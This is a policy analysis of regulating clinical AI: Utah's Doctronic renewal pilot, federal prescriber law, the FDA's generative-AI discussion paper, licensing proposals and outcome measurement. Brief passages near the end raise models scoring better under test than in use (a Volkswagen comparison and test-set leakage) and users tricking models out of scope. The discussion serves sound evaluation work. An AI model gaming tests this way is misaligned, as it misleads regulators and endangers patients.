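Gerke, Cohen and Parikh raise two questions under federal law, which Utah cannot waive. The first is whether Doctronic's software is a medical device. If it is, the company would normally need FDA authorisation even for a pilot, and the software does not appear to have had a premarket review.

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell KSL whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the sandbox law, used the phrase "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, but he meant that automation should support human judgement.

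Calling the software a practitioner doesn't settle whether it is also a device. UpDoc's insulin software, for example, does part of a doctor's work and is a device. While a physician approves every renewal, Doctronic could try to argue that its software qualifies for the decision-support exemption. That argument fails once the pilot reaches autonomy and the software sends renewals to the pharmacy by itself, so the case for treating it as a device is strongest at that stage.

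The second question is whether software may authorise a prescription. Gerke explains that under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act a prescriber must authorise a refill, meaning a "practitioner licensed by law", which she reads as a licensed human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (covered in the next section), would let AI qualify as a prescriber under certain conditions. This suggests that the bill's supporters also doubt that current law allows it.

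Utah answers that a licensed physician does authorise each refill, "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. This resembles a standing order, under which a nurse gives a vaccine without asking a doctor about each patient. The argument is reasonable, but the state's own agreement weakens it. Schedule A allows Doctronic to authorise renewals "using its artificial intelligence technology", and it protects clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber. If the physician were really authorising each renewal, neither provision would be needed after the first phase. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, likewise told the Los Angeles Times that each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it.

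Utah also hasn't licensed the software, only promised not to punish unlicensed practice, which makes it harder to describe the software itself as a "practitioner licensed by law". These problems barely affect the opening phases, in which physicians approve every prescription. Technology Networks' summary of the later plan describes the AI as working without human oversight of individual decisions after 250 renewals, but omits the retrospective review of the next 1,000 patients. That review would not supply the missing authorisation, though, because it would come after the patient had collected the tablets.

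Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the same questions. The regulatory authorisation Nolla claims is its agreement with Utah. The AI office replies that its pilots don't change the FDA's powers and that it coordinates with federal partners. No state agreement changes those powers, and neither point establishes that the pilots comply with federal law.

The FDA has taken no action against the renewal pilot. A spokesperson told KSL that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Gerke thinks the pilot's future depends on whether the FDA continues not to intervene. If the agency did intervene, Utah's promise would not protect the companies or their named physicians, because it binds only the state's licensing division.

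## Testing and licensing AI as doctors are tested and licensed

Utah negotiates with one company at a time, but the FDA needs a method that works for every product. In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency began to ask whether it could borrow a method from the way medicine tests and supervises new doctors. Generative AI is software, such as a language model, that composes its output instead of choosing from a fixed list.

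The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that it proposes no policy change and does not tell companies what evidence to submit. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

Nobody can test a language model on every question a patient might ask, and licensing AI like doctors is meant to address that problem. Examiners do not test a doctor on every case she might meet either. They sample her knowledge, watch her work under supervision and then let her practise. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based approach" for AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*.

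### Independence and harm

The FDA would first rate each function of a product on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, from providing information without recommending an action, such as a heart risk score, to recommending an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting unsupervised. The second is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

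Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department visit is high, even though both are only advice. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because the stroke drug can cause fatal bleeding in the brain.

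The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum and would judge what an output does in practice, so a company could not lower its product's position through careful wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can direct action without words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA would also look at where conversations realistically lead, because one that begins with general facts about blood pressure can end by telling the patient to stop taking a tablet.

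The scale from A0 to A4 separates software that waits for approval from software that acts while someone monitors it. The FDA's level for action under supervision could cover both, even though this distinction is the one that matters most in the dispute over human review.

The grid also lowers the risk rating when a clinician supervises the AI, whether or not she catches its errors. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid's two axes to an existing standard for device safety, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On that reading, a more independent AI gets less oversight and so is more likely to cause harm. That is a sensible starting assumption, but the experiments described earlier found that many reviewers accept wrong advice, and a reviewer can add errors of her own. If a company wants a lower risk rating because a doctor checks the output, the FDA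 should ask it to measure how much the check improves the output.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also does not explain how the grid relates to the agency's three legal classes of device, or how much evidence it would want for each part of the grid.

### What the exam would cover

The equivalent of the written exam is *benchmarking*, which means running the product on large sets of test cases without involving patients. The FDA would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it. A high score for the underlying language model would not be enough, because the instructions and safeguards around the model also affect its answers.

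Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the FDA would choose according to the product's use and risk.

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How soon it sends someone for help, and whether it sends too many or too few |
| Staying within its scope | Whether a user can trick it, or a long conversation can lead it astray |
| Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
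| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and not settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses for weight and kidney function, unit conversions, impossible values |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, no pressure on the patient, automation bias |
| Reliability | The same answer when someone repeats or rephrases the question |
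| Results for different groups | Dialects, accents, reading levels and demographic groups |
| Acting as an agent | Safe planning, noticing a tool's mistakes, pausing for a human before an irreversible step |

This list is a better test for a language model than a medical exam would be, because it includes abilities that examiners take for granted in a person. A model may know cardiology and still fail to convert pounds to kilograms, which a doctor who knows cardiology can almost certainly do. The list also checks whether the model's answer changes when it is asked the same question ten times, a test nobody gives a doctor.

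The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" for a related reason. The Chamber argues that the word implies a general, human-like ability, and it would prefer tests of the particular tasks a product is meant to perform. The practical difference may be small, since the FDA would already choose the elements by intended use. But the objection is a useful reminder that passing does not prove the software can do everything a doctor with the same score can do.

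Companies would have to set their scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Language models could serve as graders if they met the same condition.

### From stored cases to live patients

Good test scores may not predict how a product performs in a clinic, so the FDA adds *clinical confirmation*. The FDA describes five forms, which Innolitics ranks by rigour and by how much they expose patients. Suppose a company builds an agent that questions people about their blood pressure and recommends dose changes.

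1. Retrospective evaluation. The company runs the agent on records from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment. The agent works alongside a clinic in real time, but nobody treating the patients sees its recommendations.
3. Standardised patients. Trained actors play people with high blood pressure and talk to the agent.
4. Clinician adjudication. Clinicians judge what the agent recommended in real cases, with or without knowing where each recommendation came from.
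5. A prospective study. The agent takes part in the care of new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Not every product would need the last of these, but the earlier forms don't fully test a product that talks to patients. A patient in an old record answered a doctor's questions, and the agent cannot ask him others, such as whether he has started taking ibuprofen, which raises blood pressure. The agent also cannot ask its own questions in shadow deployment if it only listens to the doctor's conversation. Actors can answer the agent's questions, but they know their story better than many real patients do.

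The Chamber asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. Shadow deployment would suit a product that works from a fixed set of facts, such as one that calculates a dose from blood tests, much better than one used mainly to find out what is wrong with a patient.

Shadow deployment could also help settle the argument over human review, at little extra cost. The clinic could record the doctor's own decision and the agent's recommendation, then show her the recommendation and record her final decision. Independent experts could score all three. The clinic could then estimate how well the software, the doctor and the two together perform on the same patients, which hardly any published comparisons do.

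### Accepting less certainty before sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watch for falling performance.

Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics has pressed the FDA to make this trade since 2024. The firm calls premarket studies a snapshot of one version in one population, and warns that their cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics sells regulatory services to these companies, so it is not neutral, but its snapshot point is sound because a product that changes every few months will soon differ from the version in the trial.

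With monitoring, however, patients rather than the company bear the harm, because errors reach them before anyone counts the errors. Suppose a product has a million conversations a month and makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000. Reviewers who read a random 1% would expect to find 10 mistakes. If an update doubles the error rate, they would expect to find 20, which is enough to make them suspect a problem. By the end of that month, about 1,000 more patients would have received seriously wrong advice.

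For a small product, monitoring may not even detect a change in rare errors because the sample would be too small, as with the audits of ChestLink's X-ray reports. The trade is therefore most reasonable for products whose errors do limited harm and whose reviewers read enough cases to notice a change. A product for strep throat might qualify, but one for stroke would not, because an audit the next month would come too late to help a patient harmed by an error.

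Lenz, whose firm advises device makers, doubts that the FDA will go through with it. Earlier guidance already let the agency use data collected after sale to resolve questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, while the testing ideas fit existing law. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* predicts that the whole approach would almost certainly need new statutes.

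### The comments and what followed

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

In its comment, filed on the deadline of 19 October, the Chamber supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, two companies could place similar products differently. The Chamber also worries that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design products to fall just inside the easier category. That concern is fair, because the boundary of the decision-support exemption has already strongly influenced product design.

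The Chamber is less convincing when it asks the FDA not to presume that software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians. The Chamber is right that a tool that prepares questions for next week's appointment is safer than one that changes a dose today. But the FDA's presumption is reasonable because patients are less able to notice a wrong answer.

Disagreement about who should do the monitoring predates this paper. In 2025 the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and got more than 100 comments. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new requirements. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to focus on riskier devices and address hospitals' lack of resources, according to 24x7.

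The FDA appears not to have published any guidance on generative AI since the comment period closed. Rick Abramson, who leads its digital health centre, told STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", some of it broad and some on narrower topics (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* quotes the interview). Covington thinks this could take months or years. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the agency issued an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance years later. Until then it made policy through individual decisions, and it could do so again.

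Congress may act too. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a draft of the PATIENT AI Act that Senator Bill Cassidy released on 29 October. The bill would let outside reviewers assess low- and moderate-risk software, set up a pilot for better monitoring after sale, and require a public meeting on who should be liable when AI is involved in care. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, so someone else would have to take the bill forward. Also on 29 October, the AMA published a liability brief warning that physicians could be blamed for systems they cannot adequately oversee or overrule.

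### What the FDA has allowed so far

UpDoc's insulin software is the nearest thing to a precedent. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Innolitics, a language model talks to the patient, but fixed rules approved by a clinician determine the dose. The clearance is therefore good evidence that the FDA will accept a conversational product that changes treatment within limits, but not that it would let a language model choose the treatment.

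Innolitics cites UpDoc as an example of a cleared language-model function, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI and none that was "generative AI-enabled". The most likely explanation is that the two count differently, and that the FDA does not regard the conversational layer as the part that makes UpDoc a medical device. If so, the agency should say where it draws that line, because other companies will want to copy the design.

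Several products have a *breakthrough designation*, which gives a company more help from the FDA during development but does not permit it to sell the product. Two of them draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. Another, RecovryAI's chatbot, supports patients at home after joint surgery, who cannot easily judge its answers.

The FDA is already testing the trade between evidence and monitoring in a small pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice. Offering that service in Illinois would conflict with the state's ban on AI therapy, because a federal pilot does not by itself override state rules about who may practise.

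The most ambitious federal effort is ADVOCATE, a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). It funds AI agents to care for people with serious heart disease, with the goal of FDA authorisation, and a second kind of agent to supervise them. The FDA asks in its paper whether such "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the monitoring, and recognises that someone would have to evaluate them too. Fatigue doesn't affect a supervising agent, but if it runs on a model similar to that of the agent it supervises, it may miss errors because it makes the same ones.

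### Proposals for a licence

The FDA borrows ideas from medical training but would still authorise the software as a product. Some researchers want to go further and license it. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman and colleagues asked whether it was time to license AI as a medical practitioner. They argue that device law fits software with one defined use, while a general clinical model can do a range of work more like a clinician's.

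Bakul Patel, who used to lead digital health at the FDA, and David Blumenthal, a former national coordinator for health information technology, have made a similar case since 2024. They propose requirements for AI adapted from those for doctors, including training, examination, supervised practice and continued checks on performance. The FDA cites their 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum* as one of its sources for the competency approach.

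The most detailed plan is by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*. Software would have to pass exams and then work under supervision before it could act alone. Its licence would cover a limited scope of practice and need renewal, and a federal office would run the system. Wachter and Emanuel disagree publicly about how soon doctors will become a hindrance to AI, yet both support the licence. This suggests that licensing does not have to wait until their disagreement is resolved, because the supervised stage would produce evidence to help settle it.

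A licence would have advantages over a one-time clearance. The office could widen the software's scope as results came in, for example from renewing prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets to changing the dose, and could narrow it again without taking the product off the market. Because a licence expires, the company would also have to keep showing that the software works, whereas a statute that permits autonomy stays in force until someone repeals it.

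But licensing works on doctors partly because they fear losing their livelihood, and because a board can suspend one doctor without affecting anyone else's patients. A company that lost its licence would lose revenue, and the suspension could cut off millions of patients in one day. A regulator might hesitate to do that even with good grounds. The office would need plans for moving patients to other care, and probably the power to suspend one function at a time.

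The exam is also a weaker signal for software than for doctors. John Norcini and colleagues found in 2014 that patients with heart attacks or heart failure were less likely to die in hospital if their foreign-trained doctors had scored higher on a US licensing exam. A score can predict results this way because people who know more medicine tend to be better at related skills the exam doesn't test. But a developer can train a model on thousands of exam-style questions, which may raise its score without improving the rest of its performance. For software, the supervised stage should therefore count for much more than the exam.

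A federal office would also depart from the present division of powers, in which states license practitioners. Fifty separate licences for the same software would waste effort, and no state board has the staff to run benchmarks on language models. But if Congress gave one office the sole power to decide, a mistake would apply in every state, and regulators could no longer compare states that permit autonomous care with states that forbid it.

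### The comparison with nurse practitioners

Supporters of licensing often point to nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who diagnose and prescribe. Their scope of practice is narrower than a doctor's. More than half of US states let them work without a doctor's supervision, and some of those states require a period of supervised practice first. A licence for AI could likewise limit the system to certain tasks and require a period of supervision before it works independently.

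The evidence on nurse practitioners suggests how a debate over licensing AI might go. In 2000 Mary Mundinger and colleagues published a trial that had assigned 1,316 primary care patients to nurse practitioners or physicians. Six months later, health was similar in both groups. In 2022 David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs and found that nurse practitioners' patients stayed longer and had more preventable hospital admissions than physicians' patients. Both results may be right, because primary care and emergency care differ. A licence for AI should therefore depend on the setting as well as the task.

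The comparison gives some support to critics of writing human-in-the-loop requirements into the rules, because such requirements can be slow to remove. Many states passed laws requiring doctors to supervise nurses, and nurses have spent decades persuading legislatures to repeal them, state by state, usually against opposition from doctors' organisations.

The comparison with licensed clinicians is weaker as an argument about safety. A nurse practitioner can see that a patient is grey and sweating, knows when a case is beyond her competence, and is personally accountable to a licensing board. Every copy of a program can also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas different nurse practitioners make different mistakes.

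### Capacity in a rural clinic

Bergman's strongest argument for autonomy concerns the supply of care, and his example is a rural clinic. If a clinician must approve everything the software does, the time clinicians have for approvals limits how many patients the clinic can treat. He argues that only software that acts alone can add capacity beyond the supply of clinicians.

Suppose the clinic has one nurse practitioner with 400 minutes a day for patients, and an ordinary visit takes 20 minutes.

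| Arrangement | Her time per patient | Patients per day | Patients on a day she is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works without AI | 20 minutes | 20 | 0 |
| AI prepares each visit and she checks it properly | 8 minutes | 50 | 0 |
| AI prepares each visit and she skims it | 2 minutes | 200 | 0 |
| AI treats four in five alone and she sees the rest | 4 minutes on average | 100 | Only those the AI can treat alone |

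With a human in the loop, the number of patients can still rise from 20 to 50, so a clinic does not need autonomous AI to see more people. If the clinician only skimmed, the number would rise further than it does with autonomy, but only because she would hardly be reviewing at all. An employer who needs more capacity but must still have a clinician sign off has a strong incentive to shorten the review. Bergman's argument is therefore strongest against poorly enforced mandates, which would provide neither full capacity nor much of a check.

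He is plainly right about the last column. Nothing that needs approval can happen when nobody is there to approve it. A doctor in a city could give approval by video, but that would take time from her other patients. In the trial at the eye clinic in Bangladesh, autonomy did add capacity.

The clinic still needs someone for the fifth of patients whom the software cannot treat. If autonomous care finds more disease, it may increase the demand for nurses and specialists. A town with an AI service may also find it harder to get funding for a clinician. A regulator could reduce that danger by licensing autonomous care first in places with a documented shortage, on condition that the company pays for a way to reach a human.

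### The Healthy Technology Act

A licence to treat patients would be of limited use to an AI if federal law allows only humans to prescribe. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 to address this. It would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if state law authorises the AI to prescribe that drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the AI as a device.

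The bill would resolve Gerke's doubt about whether software can be a "practitioner licensed by law". It probably would not currently help Doctronic, because the company has not disclosed any FDA authorisation and Utah has not passed a law that lets software prescribe.

Requiring both approvals makes sense because the FDA would examine the product and the state would decide whether to let it practise. But the bill sets no standard for performance or monitoring and does not settle who is liable. Its sponsors leave those matters to the FDA and the states.

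The House sent the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce. A 2023 version lapsed, and this one will too unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

### What it means to measure an outcome

All these proposals work only if regulators can tell good care from bad. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian distinguished three things they can look at. *Structure* is what a clinic has, such as qualified staff and working equipment. *Process* is what the staff do, such as checking a patient's potassium before renewing a drug. *Outcome* is what happens to the patient's health.

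A rule that a doctor must approve each prescription regulates process. Licensing regulates structure, although the exams and supervision it requires also test process. Critics of oversight mandates want rules about outcomes, but most of the evidence in this field, including diagnostic scores and agreement with doctors, measures process. Donabedian was cautious about judging care by outcomes, because they can take years to appear and depend on many other things.

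Blood pressure tablets, for example, are meant to prevent strokes and heart attacks that may be ten years away. No regulator can wait that long to judge a software update. Blood pressure after three months is a reasonable substitute, since trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. But a program that lowered blood pressure by giving frail patients too much medicine would score well even if some of them fainted and broke a hip.

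Rare outcomes are almost as hard to measure as slow ones. Suppose doctors' renewals lead to one serious injury in 1,000 patients, and a regulator wants to know whether the software doubles that rate. It would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. To detect a doubling of wrong decisions from 5% to 10%, it would need only about 430 in each group. Process measures therefore require fewer patients, and they are good enough when everyone agrees which decisions are wrong.

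Even the right outcome measure can mislead when the treatment is dangerous, as with the blood thinners in Utah's pilot, because a sound decision can still harm the patient. In the 1995 trial that established clot-dissolving treatment for stroke, about 6% of treated patients had a serious bleed in the brain. A regulator would have to compare large groups, or ask experts whether each decision was reasonable given the facts available at the time.

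### The sepsis alarm

Epic's sepsis alarm shows how a measure can fail before anyone tries to cheat. Epic had reported a 76% to 83% chance that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. When Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model independently, that figure was 63%, and the alarm missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

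Another Michigan team, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, found a likely reason in 2024. The model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A benchmark that included the later predictions would have given it credit for identifying cases doctors had already suspected.

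A regulator might not have found the problem by looking at the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose 100 patients in a hospital have a diagnosis of sepsis and 20 of them die. The alarm leads doctors to diagnose 50 more mild cases that they would have treated as ordinary infections, and all 50 recover, as they would have anyway. The death rate among patients with sepsis falls from 20% to 13%, although the alarm has saved nobody. The regulator would have to count deaths among all patients with a suspected infection, or randomly assign wards to work with or without the alarm.

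### Better than whom?

An outcome-based rule also needs a standard to compare the AI against. The FDA suggests either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. A program that is right in 85% of cases would pass if compared with a median clinician who is right in 80%, but fail if compared with a panel that is right in 95%.

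The median clinician's performance is a fairer standard than an expert panel's for software that will replace an ordinary appointment, because few patients are seen by a panel. But half of clinicians are better than the median, and their patients could get worse care from the software. In a rural clinic, the alternative may be a three-week wait. A regulator who required the software to match an expert panel there would deny patients better care than they now get.

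The standard should probably depend on what the software replaces. For a clinic that already has doctors, the company could show that the software performs as well as they do. For a place without doctors, it could show that patients do better than they did before. The software would also have to meet a minimum standard that isn't lowered where local care is poor, because bad care can still be better than none.

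### When the model changes

When a developer updates the language model inside another company's medical product, that company may not learn what has changed. The FDA has suggested a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*, in which the developer of a general model would give the agency confidential information about the model's training, known failures and updates. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to how the maker of a gelatine capsule can tell the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company.

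Capsule makers want to sell to drug companies, though, whereas medical devices are a tiny part of a large AI developer's business. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A simpler safeguard would be to authorise a product only if the company can keep using a fixed version of the AI model until it has tested the next one. Innolitics suggests running a set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes.

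The FDA lets companies agree on some changes with it in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. This works when a company knows what it will change, such as adding a new camera, but it is harder with a language model, where a small change to improve the tone of its answers might also affect how often it recommends an ambulance. Repeating all the benchmarks after each change would be a reasonable minimum, and software that is changed to act more independently should first go back to supervised use.

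### Hitting the target and missing the point

Companies will improve whatever the regulator measures, sometimes without improving care. New York began publishing death rates for heart surgeons around 1990. David Dranove and colleagues later studied that scheme and a similar one in Pennsylvania, and concluded that surgeons and hospitals had responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, who ended up worse off.

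An AI company with a limit on harmful renewals could stay under it by refusing everyone with kidney disease. Its record would look excellent, but the refused patients would not appear in it. The regulator should therefore count everyone who asks for the service, including the people the company turns away. The FDA's benchmarks partly do this by treating needless refusals and needless trips to hospital as failures.

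Software can also behave differently in a test than in normal use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. A medical model can do better in a test than in practice even if its developer is honest. If the test questions leak into its training data, it may give memorised answers to questions it could not otherwise have answered. Secret questions and unannounced checks on real cases both help.

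In research on performance-based regulation in other industries, Cary Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead concluded in 2003 that such rules suit problems where a regulator can define the result it wants and measure it at a reasonable cost. New Zealand's 1991 building law set a result that was hard to check early. It required houses to keep out water but let builders choose how. Many chose new designs and untreated timber, and nobody could see the rot until years later. Tens of thousands of homes leaked, and some of the builders had gone out of business by the time owners sought compensation.

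A missed case of eye disease, like the rot in those houses, develops unseen while the record shows no problem. An outcome-based rule would be easier to apply to antibiotics for strep throat, because there is a test for the infection, patients usually recover within a week, and a regulator could check how many came back or had an allergic reaction.

When outcomes are slow to appear or hidden, a regulator can require a company to find its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and prove that it follows the plan. Coglianese and David Lazer call this *management-based regulation*. For eye screening, the plan might include regrading negative results, as suggested earlier. The company could choose the method, but the regulator could require a different one if the sample was too small to find anything.

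### Who does the measuring

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its renewals in Utah, and Epic's hospital customers relied on the company's own figures for years. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that in her experience this is "not always happening". Her own institution checks AI tools itself, which the rural clinic in Bergman's example could not do.

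The FDA is considering having independent third parties keep the test sets, run part of the assessment or judge difficult cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). These third parties could keep the questions secret and give every company the same exam. But if a company can choose and pay its own assessor, assessors will compete to be lenient. It would be better for companies to pay the regulator, which would assign the assessor.

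Assessors also need to know what happened to the patients, and hospitals and insurers hold those records. A licence could require the company to obtain patients' consent to link the records, and an insurer that pays for the service could require the same.
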